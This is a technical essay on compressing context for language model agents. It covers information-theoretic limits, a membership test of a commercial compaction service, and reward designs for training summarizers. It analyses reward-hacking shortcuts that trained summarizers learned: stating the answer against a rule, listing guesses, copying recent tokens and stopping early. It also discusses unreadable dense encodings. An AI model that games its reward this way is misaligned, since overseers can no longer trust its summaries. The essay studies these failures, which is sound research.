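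For n streets, selection needs up to n × log₂ n bits and the indicator vector needs n, so in the worst case writing uses fewer bits by a factor of log₂ n. No choice of which numbers to keep can close this gap, because different notices must leave different sets of kept numbers for the answerer to tell them apart. There are as many possible notices as possible sets, so every set must stand for some notice, including the set of all n numbers. The summarizer can keep all n numbers only when the notice lists all n, so it must keep everything for that notice.

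The factor of log₂ n applies to the worst case. A notice with 30 streets takes 300 bits as a list, and the indicator vector is shorter only for notices with more than 102 streets. A summarizer that can write freely could use whichever is shorter and add one bit to indicate which it used.

### What fits in a token limit

The theorem's budget is in bits, but most systems limit tokens. A token can carry at most about 17 bits, and ordinary prose uses far fewer, so a summarizer can fit more information into the same number of tokens by writing less readable text. At 17 bits per token, the indicator vector for all 1,024 streets would fit in 61 tokens.

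In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) prompted models to shorten documents without keeping them readable for people, mixing languages, symbols and emojis. Measured with Qwen3-32B, ordinary summaries had an average surprisal of about 3.5 bits per token and the dense texts about 7.8, though some of that difference may be noise instead of information about the source. Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered questions accurately from the dense texts, while university students did worse with them than with the originals.

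In one direct comparison, dense texts gave only slightly higher accuracy than ordinary summaries of equal length. On LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, both used about 1,400 tokens per question. Accuracy was 61.1% with the summaries, 62.5% with the dense texts and 64.8% with the full conversations. Accuracy also depends on which model reads the text. On QuALITY, GPT-5.4 kept 98% of its original accuracy when it read its own dense texts, but only 75% when it read those of a Kimi model.

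Two summarizers with the same token limit can have very different budgets in bits, even if both write readable summaries. He et al. estimated that summaries by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model carried 5.5 times as much information per token as those by the 1.5-billion-parameter version, though both models knew the question in advance. Summaries meant for people need a separate readability requirement, because a token limit alone rewards dense codes.

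### When the summary has to hold the whole list

Some questions make compression impossible, even with a perfect encoding. Suppose a coding agent scans a project and records which outside packages the project depends on. After compaction, the user supplies a list of packages with known security flaws and asks whether the project uses any of them.

The user's list might contain only one package, and it could be any package. To be right every time, the summary must therefore show whether the project uses each possible package, which means recording the project's exact dependency list. If the project has N dependencies and there are U possible packages, this takes at least N × log₂(U ÷ N) bits.

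For example, if there are 100 dependencies and each package name is 32 bits long, U is 2³². The summary needs at least 2,536 bits, while storing the list itself takes 3,200. With longer names, the saving is an even smaller fraction of the list's size.

An approximate record doesn't help much either, because small errors add up. Suppose the record never misses a dependency but wrongly reports 1% of other packages as dependencies. If the user asks about 1,000 packages that the project doesn't use, at least one false alarm is almost certain. Keeping the chance of any false alarm to 5% requires an error rate of about 1 in 20,000 per package. Achieving that with a Bloom filter, a standard tool for approximate records, takes about 2,050 bits. For a list of a million packages, it takes about 3,490 bits, which is more than it takes to store the dependencies in full.

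These figures assume that any package is possible. If projects chose only from 4,096 popular packages, each name would need only 12 bits, and 100 names would fit in 1,200 bits. A budget much smaller than the source therefore depends on knowing something about the likely sources or questions, or on accepting errors.

### A test with 15,000 web addresses

Tirmazi and colleagues used the theorem to measure Anthropic's compaction endpoint, a commercial service that summarizes a conversation once it passes a set length. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.8 and chose membership questions, which ask whether an item is on a list, because the best possible budget for these is known.

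The researchers put 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, into a conversation. In the compaction prompt, they explained that only membership questions would follow and asked for whatever representation would lead to the fewest wrong answers. After compaction, they asked 200 questions, each in a separate request that contained only the summary. Half were about addresses on the list and half about other addresses from the same dataset. They ran the test three times with different samples.

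For comparison, they calculated how a Bloom filter of the same size would do. A Bloom filter starts as a row of zeros. A mathematical function assigns each address on the list to one or more positions in the row, and the filter puts a 1 there. To check an address, the answerer looks at its positions. If any of them holds a 0, the address was not on the list. If all of them hold a 1, it probably was, but other addresses may have put the 1s there. The filter therefore never misses an address on the list but accepts some that were not. When half of the questions are about unlisted addresses, a filter of B bits for N addresses has an error of

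error = ½ × e^(−(ln 2)² × B ÷ N).

At 14,300 bits, less than one bit per address, this gives 0.32.

| Run | Size (kilobits) | Listed addresses missed | Unlisted addresses accepted | Error | Bloom filter of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.3 | 97% | 4% | 0.505 | 0.32 |
| Second | 13.6 | 79% | 28% | 0.535 | 0.32 |
| Third | 14.8 | 63% | 48% | 0.555 | 0.31 |
| Full list, no compaction | 7,280 | 4% | 0% | 0.02 | – |

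An answerer that always said no would have an error of 0.5, so the summaries were no better than guessing. When Opus 4.8 could see the full list, its error was only 0.02, so the loss came from compaction.

The summaries described the kinds of address on the list, such as fake PayPal pages, files that spread malware, and sites about Quebec and hockey. These descriptions were useless here, though reasonable for many other purposes, because the unlisted addresses came from the same dataset and fitted them just as well.

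Keeping some addresses word for word wouldn't have helped much either. The summaries were about 1,800 characters long, enough for roughly 30 of the 15,000 addresses, and keeping those would have lowered the error only from 0.5 to 0.499. To do much better at this length, the summarizer had to write a code.

The comparison slightly favors the Bloom filter, because the researchers counted eight bits for every character of the summary. A filter written in ordinary letters and digits would hold about six bits per character. That would raise its error to about 0.36, still far below the results in the table. The prompt also set no length limit. A filter of about 100 kilobits, seven times the size of the summaries but only 1.4% of the full list, would have matched the error of 0.02.

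Tirmazi and colleagues caution that they tested one service with one model, one prompt and one kind of question, and that other services or later versions may do better. The theorem also covers only how much information a message can hold, not whether a language model can write or read it. The model would have to calculate positions for 15,000 addresses to build a Bloom filter, and look up individual bits in a long string to use it. The summaries' omissions meet the definition of culpable, since a better message of the same size exists, but it is an open question whether a language model could use such a code without help. Tirmazi and colleagues suggest giving the agent a separate tool that maintains the filter outside the model's context.

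Compaction did better in a test with more room for each fact. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) gave Claude 2,000 facts about drugs, which compaction shortened by a factor of 36.7 to about 3,000 characters. Counted in the same way, that is about 12 bits per fact, compared with about one bit per web address. Claude then answered 8 of 20 randomly chosen questions correctly and said the information was gone for the other 12. The sample is small, but the absence of wrong answers is encouraging. In the web address test, the model had to answer yes or no, so it couldn't reply that the information was gone.

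### Repeated compaction

The theorem covers a single compaction, but a long session can involve many. Each compaction after the first starts from text that contains the previous summary, so it can't recover anything an earlier one lost. In *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, 9.7% of sessions had at least one compaction. Those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions, and the 1% of them with the most had 33 or more.

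If every compaction lost a random 10% of the remaining facts, about 3% would be left after 33 compactions. Real losses may be smaller, because old facts can be carried over from a summary that already fits the budget, or larger, because new material has to fit in the same space. Tirmazi and colleagues leave open how errors grow with the number of compactions.

### Questioners that read the summary first

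The theorem doesn't cover adaptive questioners either, because their questions depend on the outcomes of the coin tosses. Step 3 of the proof averages over the tosses, which works only if the question doesn't depend on them.

The closest known result comes from Ajtai, Braverman and colleagues (2022), in *The White-Box Adversarial Data Stream Model*. They study programs that process a stream of data with little memory while an adversary sees everything in that memory, including past random choices, and picks the next data accordingly. They prove that if a randomized program withstands such an adversary and can solve a one-way communication problem, then Alice and Bob can solve it without randomness, using a message of the same length.

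This can make the required message much longer. Suppose an agent must remember a file of n bits well enough to say later whether another file is identical. With random choices, it can store a short fingerprint of the file, whose length grows only with log n. Without random choices, it needs about n bits. A questioner who can see the fingerprint and knows how the agent made it can look for a different file with the same fingerprint and ask about that one.

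Cryptography offers a partial defense. Ajtai and colleagues use fingerprints for which finding two files with the same fingerprint would take an impractical amount of computing. *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (2014) defines filters that stay accurate even when an adversary chooses each question based on earlier answers. *Bloom Filters, Adaptivity, and the Dictionary Problem* (2017) describes how cryptography can provide that protection. It also describes a filter that corrects a false positive after someone has asked about it, but needs more space to do so.

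A summarizer can't hide errors in a readable summary. Anyone who compares the water notice from the first example with its summary can see that the contractor is missing. The summarizer can still correct errors, for example by adding the contractor after a question exposes the gap, but under a fixed budget it then has to cut something else.

A questioner trained to find gaps will therefore nearly always succeed when the summary is much shorter than the source, which leaves the summarizer nothing to learn from. Weighting the gaps by how often people ask about them, as in the first example, restores some of the signal, and fixing the questions before the summarizer writes restores more. The table compares these options for four 40-token summaries of the water notice:

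| Summary | Score when the questioner picks any gap | Points lost for the most important gap | Average score on questions fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, streets | 0% | 20 | 65% |
| Time, helpline | 0% | 25 | 50% |
| Streets, bottled water | 0% | 40 | 45% |
| Streets, contractor | 0% | 40 | 30% |

The weighted penalty separates the first two summaries but not the last two, which both lack the shut-off time. Once the questioner has found that gap, the rest of the summary makes no difference. Questions fixed in advance rank all four, because every fact in a summary has some chance of earning points.

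There have to be many fixed questions. If both summaries are tested on only one, the summary with the time and the streets beats the one with the time and the helpline in 25% of cases, loses in 10% and ties in the rest. The summarizer also must not see the questions, and they should change between training rounds. Otherwise it could learn to answer only those questions.

Fixed questions can still be hard. Roughgarden describes a result by the computer scientist Andrew Yao that for any one-way communication problem, some distribution of sources and questions is as hard on average as the worst case. For the water notice, that means asking about all five facts equally often. The best possible score at 40 tokens is then 40%, the same as against an oblivious questioner.

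However, equal weights don't train the summarizer to vary what it includes. Always keeping the time and the streets also scores 40% under equal weights, although an oblivious questioner would reduce its score to zero. To discourage this strategy, the questioner can give more weight to facts that recent summaries left out, as long as it sets the weights before the summarizer writes the next summary. A summarizer that kept repeating the time and the streets would then face more and more questions about the other three facts.

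## Ways to put length into the reward, and the shortcuts that remain

The choice of questions determines how much reward a summarizer gets in training for including each fact, but the reward also has to account for length. Several groups trained summarizers with reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026 and handled length in different ways. Their summarizers write for another model instead of a person, so the papers usually call the task compression.

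*EFFCOMP* (Tungsununtham, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2026) penalizes every token. *Cmprsr* (Zakazov, Sharipov and colleagues, 2025) sets a target ratio and penalizes only the excess. TaC-C, the system in *Thinking as Compression*, has a fixed length limit, and so does Delta-KL, the reward in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) leaves length out of the reward and relies on the agent's context window, the amount of text the agent can read at once.

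| System | Does the summarizer see the question? | How length enters | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| EffComp | Yes | Price on every token | Keeping everything or nothing, on unsuitable questions |
| TaC-C | Yes | Text cut at the budget, smaller reward for exceeding it | Stating the answer |
| Cmprsr | No | Penalty for exceeding a target ratio | Listing possible answers |
| Delta-KL | Sees the task, but not the next steps | Limit of 512 tokens, penalty for reaching it | Copying the latest tokens |
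| CompactionRL | Sees the task, but not the next steps | Size of the context window | None reported |

### How much loss a price allows

EffComp answers questions from 30 retrieved Wikipedia documents. One model picks the ten documents most relevant to the question. A small sentence selector then decides which of their sentences to keep, and the answerer sees only those. If τ is the length of the kept text divided by the length of the original, the selector's reward is

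α + (1 − α) × (1 − τ) for a right answer, and

−(1 − α) × (1 − τ) for a wrong one.

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much accuracy matters compared with length.

Suppose α is 0.8 and the answerer gets 90% of questions right when it has the full text. Copying the text earns 0.8 for each right answer and nothing for a wrong one, an average of 0.72. Cutting the text to a tenth earns 0.98 for a right answer and −0.18 for a wrong one. The average stays above 0.72 as long as accuracy is above about 78%, so the selector can remove nine tenths of the text, lose about 12 points of accuracy, and still match the reward for copying. Tungsununtham and colleagues set α to 0.95, which raises the break-even point to 86.5%.

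| Accuracy with the full text | Break-even accuracy at a tenth of the length, α = 0.8 | Same, α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77.6% | 86.5% |
| 70% | 63.8% | 68.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 35% | 39.7% | 36.3% |

The last row shows that the formula, oddly, penalizes a wrong answer more when the text is short. So if the answerer fails most questions, cutting text raises the reward only if it improves the answers. This protects against a shortcut, because if short texts earned a bonus even when the answer was wrong, the selector could collect it on hard questions by deleting everything.

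Some training questions would still teach the selector the wrong behavior. If the answerer fails a question even with the full text, the selector does best by keeping every sentence and avoiding the penalty. If the answerer already knows the answer, the selector does best by deleting every sentence. Tungsununtham and colleagues removed both kinds of question. They used HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions need facts from more than one article, and about 20,000 of its 90,000 training questions remained after this step and a cut-off for long inputs.

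The break-even figures describe the average reward, but the training procedure rescales the rewards. The selector makes eight attempts at each question, and the procedure subtracts their average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the spread. When all eight attempts lead to right answers, they differ only in length and α cancels out, so the shortest attempt gets the same rescaled reward whether α is 0.8 or 0.95. α still matters when a group contains both right and wrong answers, and when the researchers use the reward to choose the final version of the selector. Training can therefore tolerate a different loss from the one in the table.

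### Limits, targets and prices

TaC-C multiplies the reward for the answer by a factor that depends on length. The factor is 1 within the budget and falls linearly to zero at a set margin above it. With a budget of 40 tokens and a margin of 25%, a 45-token text would get half the reward, and the answerer would not receive its last five tokens. The margin gives the cut-off some of the smoothness that Stöpler and colleagues wanted from a length penalty.

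Cmprsr adds a length score to a quality score that runs from 0 to 1:

length score = 1 − (achieved ratio − target ratio), or 1 if the text is within the target.

Only tokens past the target lower the length score. Suppose the target for the water notice is 0.4 and quality is the share of household questions answered. The shut-off time and the streets fit within the target. The bottled water would add 0.20 to quality and take 0.20 off the length score, so including it makes no difference. The helpline would add 0.10 and take off 0.20, so including it would lower the reward. With a target of 0.8, the first four facts would all fit without a deduction. If every token brought the same deduction from the start, the helpline would never be worth including. The TREC rule for definition questions similarly deducted only for length beyond an allowance.

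Without specific training, language models often fail to follow a requested compression ratio. Zakazov and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to keep 10%, 30% and 50% of meeting transcripts, and it kept about 8%, 11% and 11%. Cmprsr, which they trained from Qwen3-4B, kept 10%, 32% and 53%.

Such differences can make scores misleading. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the researchers asked for a tenth of each problem's text. The untrained Qwen3-4B kept 46% of the text on average, and Cmprsr kept 13%. The answerer solved 67% of the problems from Qwen3-4B's longer versions and only 13% from Cmprsr's.

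Under a fixed limit, the only drawback of adding a token is that it displaces another, so the limit matters little when there is little else to include. This seems to have been the case for TaC-C. With Llama-3.1-8B, its average F1 score, which measures how many words the given answer shares with the correct one, was 70.1 when it could keep a quarter of the source and 70.0 when it could keep an eighth. On LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, it could keep a quarter of the text but used about 1%. TaC-C was given the question and needed little space, so the size of the budget hardly affected what it learned.

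EffComp penalizes length instead of limiting it, and its lengths varied widely. Without the step that picks ten documents, the selector kept about 2.5% of the text on one set of HotpotQA questions and 62% on NarrativeQA, which asks about stories and film scripts. The extra length on NarrativeQA may have been unnecessary, because when one version of the document-picking step ran first, the selector kept only 5% of the text and accuracy was still 12%. Tungsununtham and colleagues warn that varying lengths can also lead to unexpectedly high costs, and suggest using a fixed ratio.

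### Stated answers and lists of guesses

If a summarizer has seen the question, its most efficient summary is the answer itself. TaC-C's prompt forbids this, and a rule sets the reward to zero when it detects that the text states the answer. When the researchers removed the rule, the share of texts that broke it rose from 0.9% to 71.7%. The share of exactly correct answers also rose, from 51.8% to 61.7%, while the texts stayed about the same length.

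A length limit does not prevent this shortcut. An answer usually takes only a few words, so a tighter limit increases the incentive to state it instead of giving the evidence.

The rule probably misses some cases. *Thinking as Compression* prints, as a good example, one of TaC-C's texts for a question about which of two films came out earlier. The text gives the two years, which is the evidence the answerer needs, and then names the earlier film.

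The answerer can't check an answer that comes without evidence, though someone who wants only one answer may not mind. Tungsununtham and colleagues give an example from RECOMP, an earlier system whose summarizer writes in its own words. Its 20-token summary placed the actor Ben Stein in the wrong superhero film, and the answerer named that film's director. EffComp kept 88 tokens of original sentences about the right film, *The Mask*, and the answerer named the right director.

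Keeping whole sentences prevents invented answers, but a selector can still favor the sentence that contains the answer over the ones that explain it. EffComp's first training stage teaches this, because it labels a sentence as worth keeping only if it contains the correct answer. The selector kept 76% of the sentences that HotpotQA marks as necessary after that stage alone, and 91% after the second stage, which uses the reward. The answerer often needed the connecting sentences, so dropping them lowered the reward.

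A summarizer that hasn't seen the question can't state the answer, but it can guess likely questions. Zakazov and colleagues first rewarded their model, Cmprsr, for correct answers to questions about the source, as in a questioner-summarizer game. It learned to list many possible answers instead of summarizing.

For the water notice, such a list might contain a time, some street names and a phone number, with no indication of what they refer to. An answerer asked when the water goes off would pick the only time on the list. If the notice also gave the helpline's hours, the answerer might pick the wrong time. The list resembles the Summary Loop's templates, since both are rewarded for containing the right words even though they don't show how those words are related.

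The researchers then changed what the reward measured. Another model writes a summary of the full text, and the reward depends on how well the answerer could predict that summary from Cmprsr's shortened text:

quality = 1 ÷ (1 + average surprisal per token).

A list of names and numbers does little to help predict whole sentences, so the old shortcut is less useful. Under the new reward, Cmprsr also loses little reward by leaving out the helpline if the other model's summary leaves it out, even if 10% of households ask about it.

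Question answering still improved on meeting transcripts, the kind of text used in training. With a target of 30%, Cmprsr scored 0.35 and the untrained model scored 0.20, although Cmprsr also kept more of the text (32%, compared with 24%). On LongBench, a collection of other long documents, both scored 0.19.

### Copying within a limit

A length limit stops the summarizer from copying the whole source, but the summarizer can still copy part of it. Delta-KL shows how a reward can encourage this. It trains a summarizer to shorten the reasoning of another model, the solver, while the solver works on a long problem. After 4,096 tokens of reasoning, the system keeps the last 128 tokens word for word and replaces the rest with a summary of at most 512 tokens.

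This method uses no written questions and tests whether the solver would continue from the summary as it would from its full reasoning. Before training, the researchers sample eight continuations from the full reasoning, each up to 1,024 tokens long. They then measure how much less likely each token becomes when the solver has only the summary. The average of these losses estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

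This plain average strongly favored copying the most recent tokens, probably because most of the next words depend on what came just before, such as the sentence in progress or the notation in use. Only a few depend on a result from much earlier.

Suppose a continuation has 100 tokens, of which 95 depend on recent text and five on an earlier result. A copy of the recent text predicts the 95 perfectly but loses 2 points of log-probability on each of the five. A summary that includes the earlier result but paraphrases the recent text loses 0.2 points on each of the 95.

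| Text | Loss on each of the 95 tokens | Loss on each of the 5 tokens | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the latest tokens | 0 | 2 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Summary | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |

The copy scores better on the plain average, even though the solver may be stuck without the earlier result. Delta-KL therefore weights each token by the loss that copying would cause there. In the example, the five tokens get a weight of 2 each and the others get zero, so the summary scores better. The reward also excludes any token that the summary makes more likely, so gains on some tokens can't offset losses on others.

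The weights come from a copy of the last 640 tokens, the combined size of a full-length summary and the 128 tokens that the system always keeps. The reward therefore concentrates on what that copy would miss. This resembles a questioner that fixes its questions in advance but chooses questions that a known shortcut would not answer correctly. The summarizer could still find a shortcut that the weights don't cover.

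Training reduced omissions without a larger budget. On Futoshiki, a number puzzle, a program measured the share of facts in the reasoning that appeared in each summary. That share rose from 33% to 57% with training, and the share of summaries that hit the 512-token limit fell from 66% to 19%. The solver's accuracy rose from 34.2% to 46.1%, but it had scored 45.2% with its full reasoning and no summaries, so on this puzzle training mostly undid the harm from bad summaries.

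A summary loses 1 point of reward if it reaches the length limit, and otherwise its length doesn't affect the reward. This may be why training on the length penalty alone produced such short summaries. In that training, every summary that ended before the limit got the same reward, whatever it said, and stopping very early was a safe way to avoid the penalty. The solver got 48.1% of competition mathematics problems right with these summaries, compared with 55.3% when the summarizer was untrained and 59.3% when it was trained on the full reward.

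Staying within the token limit doesn't explain the benefit of the full reward either. The researchers asked the untrained summarizer for fewer words and doubled its token limit. It then hit the limit about half as often, but its accuracy fell slightly to 54.6%.

TaC-C ran the same kind of test by removing the reward for correct answers. The texts shrank from 9.9% to 6.6% of the source, and exact answers fell from 51.8% to 30.3%. Removing the budget term led to longer texts and more correct answers.

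### When the full text is not the best text

The copying argument assumes that the answerer does at least as well with the full source as with any summary. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* includes a simple test in which this assumption fails. A solver with 1.5 billion parameters worked through 64 separate multiplication problems in order. With all of its earlier work in view, it got 46.9% right overall but less than 5% of the last few.

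The researchers then cut the solver's work every 2,048 tokens, keeping only the list of problems and the last 256 tokens. Accuracy rose to 74.0%. The full text contained everything in the shortened text, so the extra length itself had lowered accuracy. Untrained summaries did no better, at 72.9%, while trained summaries reached 82.2%.

The task suits copying because no problem depends on another, and the solver only needs to know how far it has got. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, a method that kept mostly recent reasoning scored 35.7%, compared with 37.5% for the full reasoning. The method often lost early information, such as the goal positions. Trained summaries scored 41.6%.

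TaC-C's results look like further evidence against the assumption. With Llama-3.1-8B as the answerer, its texts at 4x compression had an average F1 of 70.1, compared with 55.6 for the full text. But if shortness were the main reason, the longest sources should have gained the most, and they didn't:

| Dataset | Average source length (tokens) | F1 with the full text | F1 with TaC-C at 4x |
|---|---|---|---|
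| Natural Questions | 2,933 | 56.0 | 67.1 |
| MuSiQue | 2,536 | 42.3 | 59.9 |
| HotpotQA | 1,402 | 70.1 | 75.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 1,018 | 54.0 | 77.7 |

The largest gain was on the shortest sources, in a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. TaC-C had seen the question and could combine those facts in its text, and it had trained on questions from the same four datasets. With Qwen3-8B in both roles, the full text scored 60.4 on Natural Questions, higher than the 52.5 for TaC-C's text. LLMLingua-2, an older tool that deletes tokens without seeing the question, scored 41.1 with Llama at 4x, well below the full text.

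EffComp's results depend on the answerer. These are the scores on HotpotQA, for which the full text is 30 documents:

| Answerer | Full text | LLMLingua-2, about 5x | EffComp, about 40x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 34.6% | 25.0% | 36.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.8% | 30.4% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.0% | 40.2% | 45.0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better when LLMLingua-2 deleted text without seeing the question. Claude is a much stronger model than GPT-4o mini, so its lower score on the full text is suspicious. The prompt asked for an answer of one to five words, and the grader checked whether the reply contained the reference answer. Some of the difference may come from how Claude responded to the long prompt rather than what it understood.

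For passages of a few thousand tokens, there is only weak evidence that a summary written without seeing the question can beat the full source, so training on them still needs a limit or penalty on summary length. A good summary is more likely to beat the original when the source is an agent's history of tens of thousands of tokens.

### Rewarding only the finished task

CompactionRL trains such an agent without scoring its summaries separately. The agent works on a programming task, and when fewer than 10,240 tokens remain in its context window, it summarizes its history. It then continues from the summary and its two most recent steps. It can summarize up to three times. The whole run gets a reward that depends only on whether the agent completed the task, and this reward trains both the programming and the summaries.

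Li and colleagues trained two models from the GLM family, with windows of 64,000 and 80,000 tokens. They tested the models on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix problems in real software, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. In all the results below, the models could use compaction during the test.

| Training | GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench | GLM-4.7-Flash, Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench | GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench |
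|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 13.5% | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without compaction | 48.2% | 12.4% | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| CompactionRL, without training the summaries | 54.5% | 12.4% | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| CompactionRL | 56.0% | 20.2% | 66.4% | 26.2% |

Training the summaries themselves added 1.5 to 2 points on SWE-bench and 4.5 to 8 points on Terminal-Bench. The method was later used in training GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter model.

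The larger model's summaries grew longer during training. This makes sense because the reward doesn't penalize length directly, though a longer summary leaves less room for work before the next compaction. With an 80,000-token window, the agent has about 70,000 tokens to use before it must compact. An extra 3,000 tokens of summary would use about 4% of that space, while leaving out an important file name could make the whole task fail. When the researchers left the summaries out of training, the summaries became shorter.

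Some of the extra length was useful. Claude Opus 5 graded the summaries on accuracy and usefulness, with instructions not to reward length. CompactionRL's summaries averaged 3.52 out of 5, and those of the model trained without compaction averaged 3.30. The difference is small, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.42.

Length also affected how much each token influenced training. If a 2,000-token summary and the 40,000 tokens of work it replaces count equally, each summary token has 20 times as much influence as each token of work. Li and colleagues gave every token the same weight. Without this correction, the larger model scored 60.0% on SWE-bench, almost the same as with no training.

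The researchers also trained the larger model with a window of 160,000 tokens and no compaction. It scored 64.0% on SWE-bench when tested with that window, below CompactionRL's 66.4%. The comparison favors CompactionRL somewhat, because three compactions let an agent use up to four windows of 80,000 tokens, or 320,000 in total. Before training, the model scored about the same with the long window (59.5%) as with compaction (59.8%).

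When the summarizer is rewarded only for the finished task, it has no separate score to exploit, so listing guesses or copying recent text helps only if it helps the agent finish. But it is hard to tell from one success or failure at the end of a run which omission mattered, because an agent can fail despite a good summary or recover a missing fact by rereading a file. MaxIM, another system from 2026, still rewards the outcome but adjusts the reward according to how informative each summary is.

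## MaxIM, a running memory tested at several token limits

A single reward at the end of a run is even less informative when a model rewrites the same summary dozens of times, because a detail dropped early may not matter until the end. *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds rewards at every rewrite and tests the results at several token limits.

In the main test of MaxIM, the summarizer reads a scientific paper in pieces of about 500 tokens. After each piece, it writes a new summary, called the memory, using only the old memory and the new piece. The memory has a fixed limit, usually 500 tokens. A test paper has about 25 pieces, or 12,300 tokens, so the final memory has a compression ratio of about 0.04. The questions arrive only after the last rewrite, and a frozen answerer answers them from the final memory. The summarizer and the answerer both use Google's Gemini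 2.5 Flash.

### Rewards for prediction and support

One added reward estimates the mutual information between the memory and the answers, and the other estimates it between the memory and the text the summarizer has just read.

To score a single memory, another model, the critic, estimates the probability of the correct answers with the memory and again with the words "(no summary available)" in its place:

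prediction reward = log P(answers | memory) − log P(answers | no memory).

If the memory raises the probability of a correct answer from 1/4 to 1/2, the reward is 1 bit. If it lowers the probability from 1/4 to 1/8, the reward is −1 bit. With the subtraction, a poor memory doesn't earn a high reward just because the questions are easy.

The second reward measures how well the text that the summarizer has just read supports the new memory:

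support reward = log P(new memory | old memory and new piece) − log P(new memory | neither).

A sentence about a paper's method becomes much more likely once the critic has seen the piece that describes it, but an invented sentence doesn't, so it adds nothing to the reward or lowers it. Jeong and colleagues average both rewards over tokens. In a check on the support reward, longer memories tended to score higher before subtraction (a correlation of 0.32 with length). Subtraction changed the correlation to −0.17 and made the score much better at detecting invented content.

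Each memory also gets credit for rewards at later steps, with each step counting 90% as much as the one before. Dropping a useful fact early therefore repeatedly lowers the reward. Judging each rewrite by its immediate reward alone didn't work. When the researchers sampled eight versions of each memory and trained on the best one, the summarizer did slightly worse than one that had only a prompt.

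### Two bounds on lost information

Jeong and colleagues prove an upper bound on the reward that an agent loses by working from a memory instead of the full text:

average loss of reward ≤ √2 × R ÷ (1 − γ)² × √I.

I is the information about the answers that is in the full text but not in the memory, taken at the step where it is largest. R is the largest reward for one step, and γ is the discount factor for rewards at later steps, here 0.9. If the memory loses no information about the answers, the agent loses no reward, which is the argument for the prediction reward.

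The bound is too loose to show how much a particular loss matters. With R set to 1, the factor in front of √I is about 141, but total rewards can't differ by more than 20 in any case. The bound improves on that limit only when I is below about 0.03 bits, and one four-way question can involve 2 bits.

A second result sets a floor on the lost information, in bits:

I ≥ information in the full text about the answers − (K × log₂ V + 1).

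K is the token limit and V is the size of the vocabulary. If the right-hand side is negative, the floor is zero. Each extra token lowers the floor by at most log₂ V bits.

Jeong and colleagues use this floor to explain why their scores level off as the token limit grows. But the answers to five four-way questions hold at most 10 bits, and one token can carry about 17, so the floor is zero even for a one-token memory. The summarizer needs far more room because it doesn't know which five questions are coming. The Index problem, in which Alice has to send her whole string, is a better guide to the summarizer's difficulty.

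### Scores at each limit

The test used 338 recent papers with five multiple-choice questions each. Gemini 3.0 Flash was given the full papers and told to write questions that each required information from several sections. The answerer could also say that the memory didn't contain enough information. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost a third of a point, and declining to answer earned nothing, so random guessing would average zero.

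| Memory limit (tokens) | Prompting alone | MaxIM |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.0% | 34.3% |
| 300 | 22.4% | 50.1% |
| 500 | 31.3% | 66.4% |
| 800 | 38.9% | 67.0% |
| 1,200 | 49.4% | – |
| 2,000 | 64.3% | – |

At 500 tokens, a summarizer trained only on the reward for correct answers scored 54.4%, so most of the improvement over prompting came from ordinary reinforcement learning. The added rewards contributed another 12 points in the best run, which faded them out between 45% and 60% of the way through training. The score was about 61% when the fade started much earlier or later, and 57.1% when the added rewards never faded. The researchers chose the schedule using 44 other papers, on which the options differed by less than 3 points, so a repeat of the training might show a smaller gain.

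### Why the curve flattens

Between 100 and 500 tokens, MaxIM gained about 8 points for every 100 tokens. The next 300 tokens added 0.7 points in total, which is within the margin of error.

A curve can flatten because the questions are narrow and the memory already contains every fact they test. If households asked only about the shut-off time and the streets, a 40-token summary of the water notice would score 100% even though it lacked three facts, and a longer summary could not score higher.

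That can't be the full explanation, because the answerer still declined about 32% of the questions at both 500 and 800 tokens. The larger memories averaged 790 tokens by the end, so the extra space must have gone mostly to material that didn't help with the remaining questions. Giving the answerer the full paper would show how many of those questions it would ever attempt.

The answerer's tendency to decline questions also affects the scores. At 500 tokens, MaxIM's score and the share of declined questions imply that the answerer got about 98% of its attempts right. When the answerer had to pick one of the four options, every method scored between 87.7% and 94.0% at every limit. Even prompting at 100 tokens scored 88.3%, because a paper's topic was often enough to rule out the wrong options. The main score therefore mostly measures how often the answerer treats the evidence as sufficient.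 A summarizer trained with this answerer could learn wording that makes it more likely to answer, so a test with a different answerer would be useful. The comparison with training on correct answers alone is less affected, because that summarizer had the same opportunity to learn such wording.

The questions also come from a stochastic questioner, a fixed generator that has no access to the memory. The same model, with the same instructions, wrote the training and test questions, so the summarizer could learn what they tend to cover. An adaptive questioner would have had many missing claims to ask about. In the last five pieces of a paper, only 27% of the claims in a new piece made it into MaxIM's updated memory.

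### Surviving many rewrites

As with repeated compaction, the summarizer can't recover a detail it has dropped unless the paper mentions it again. To test how well early details survive, Jeong and colleagues retrained the summarizers and asked only about pieces 3 to 7. The summarizers rewrote the memory 13 to 22 more times after reading those pieces. MaxIM scored 48.6%, compared with 32.2% for training on correct answers alone, 17.4% for prompting and 12.5% for training to imitate good memories.

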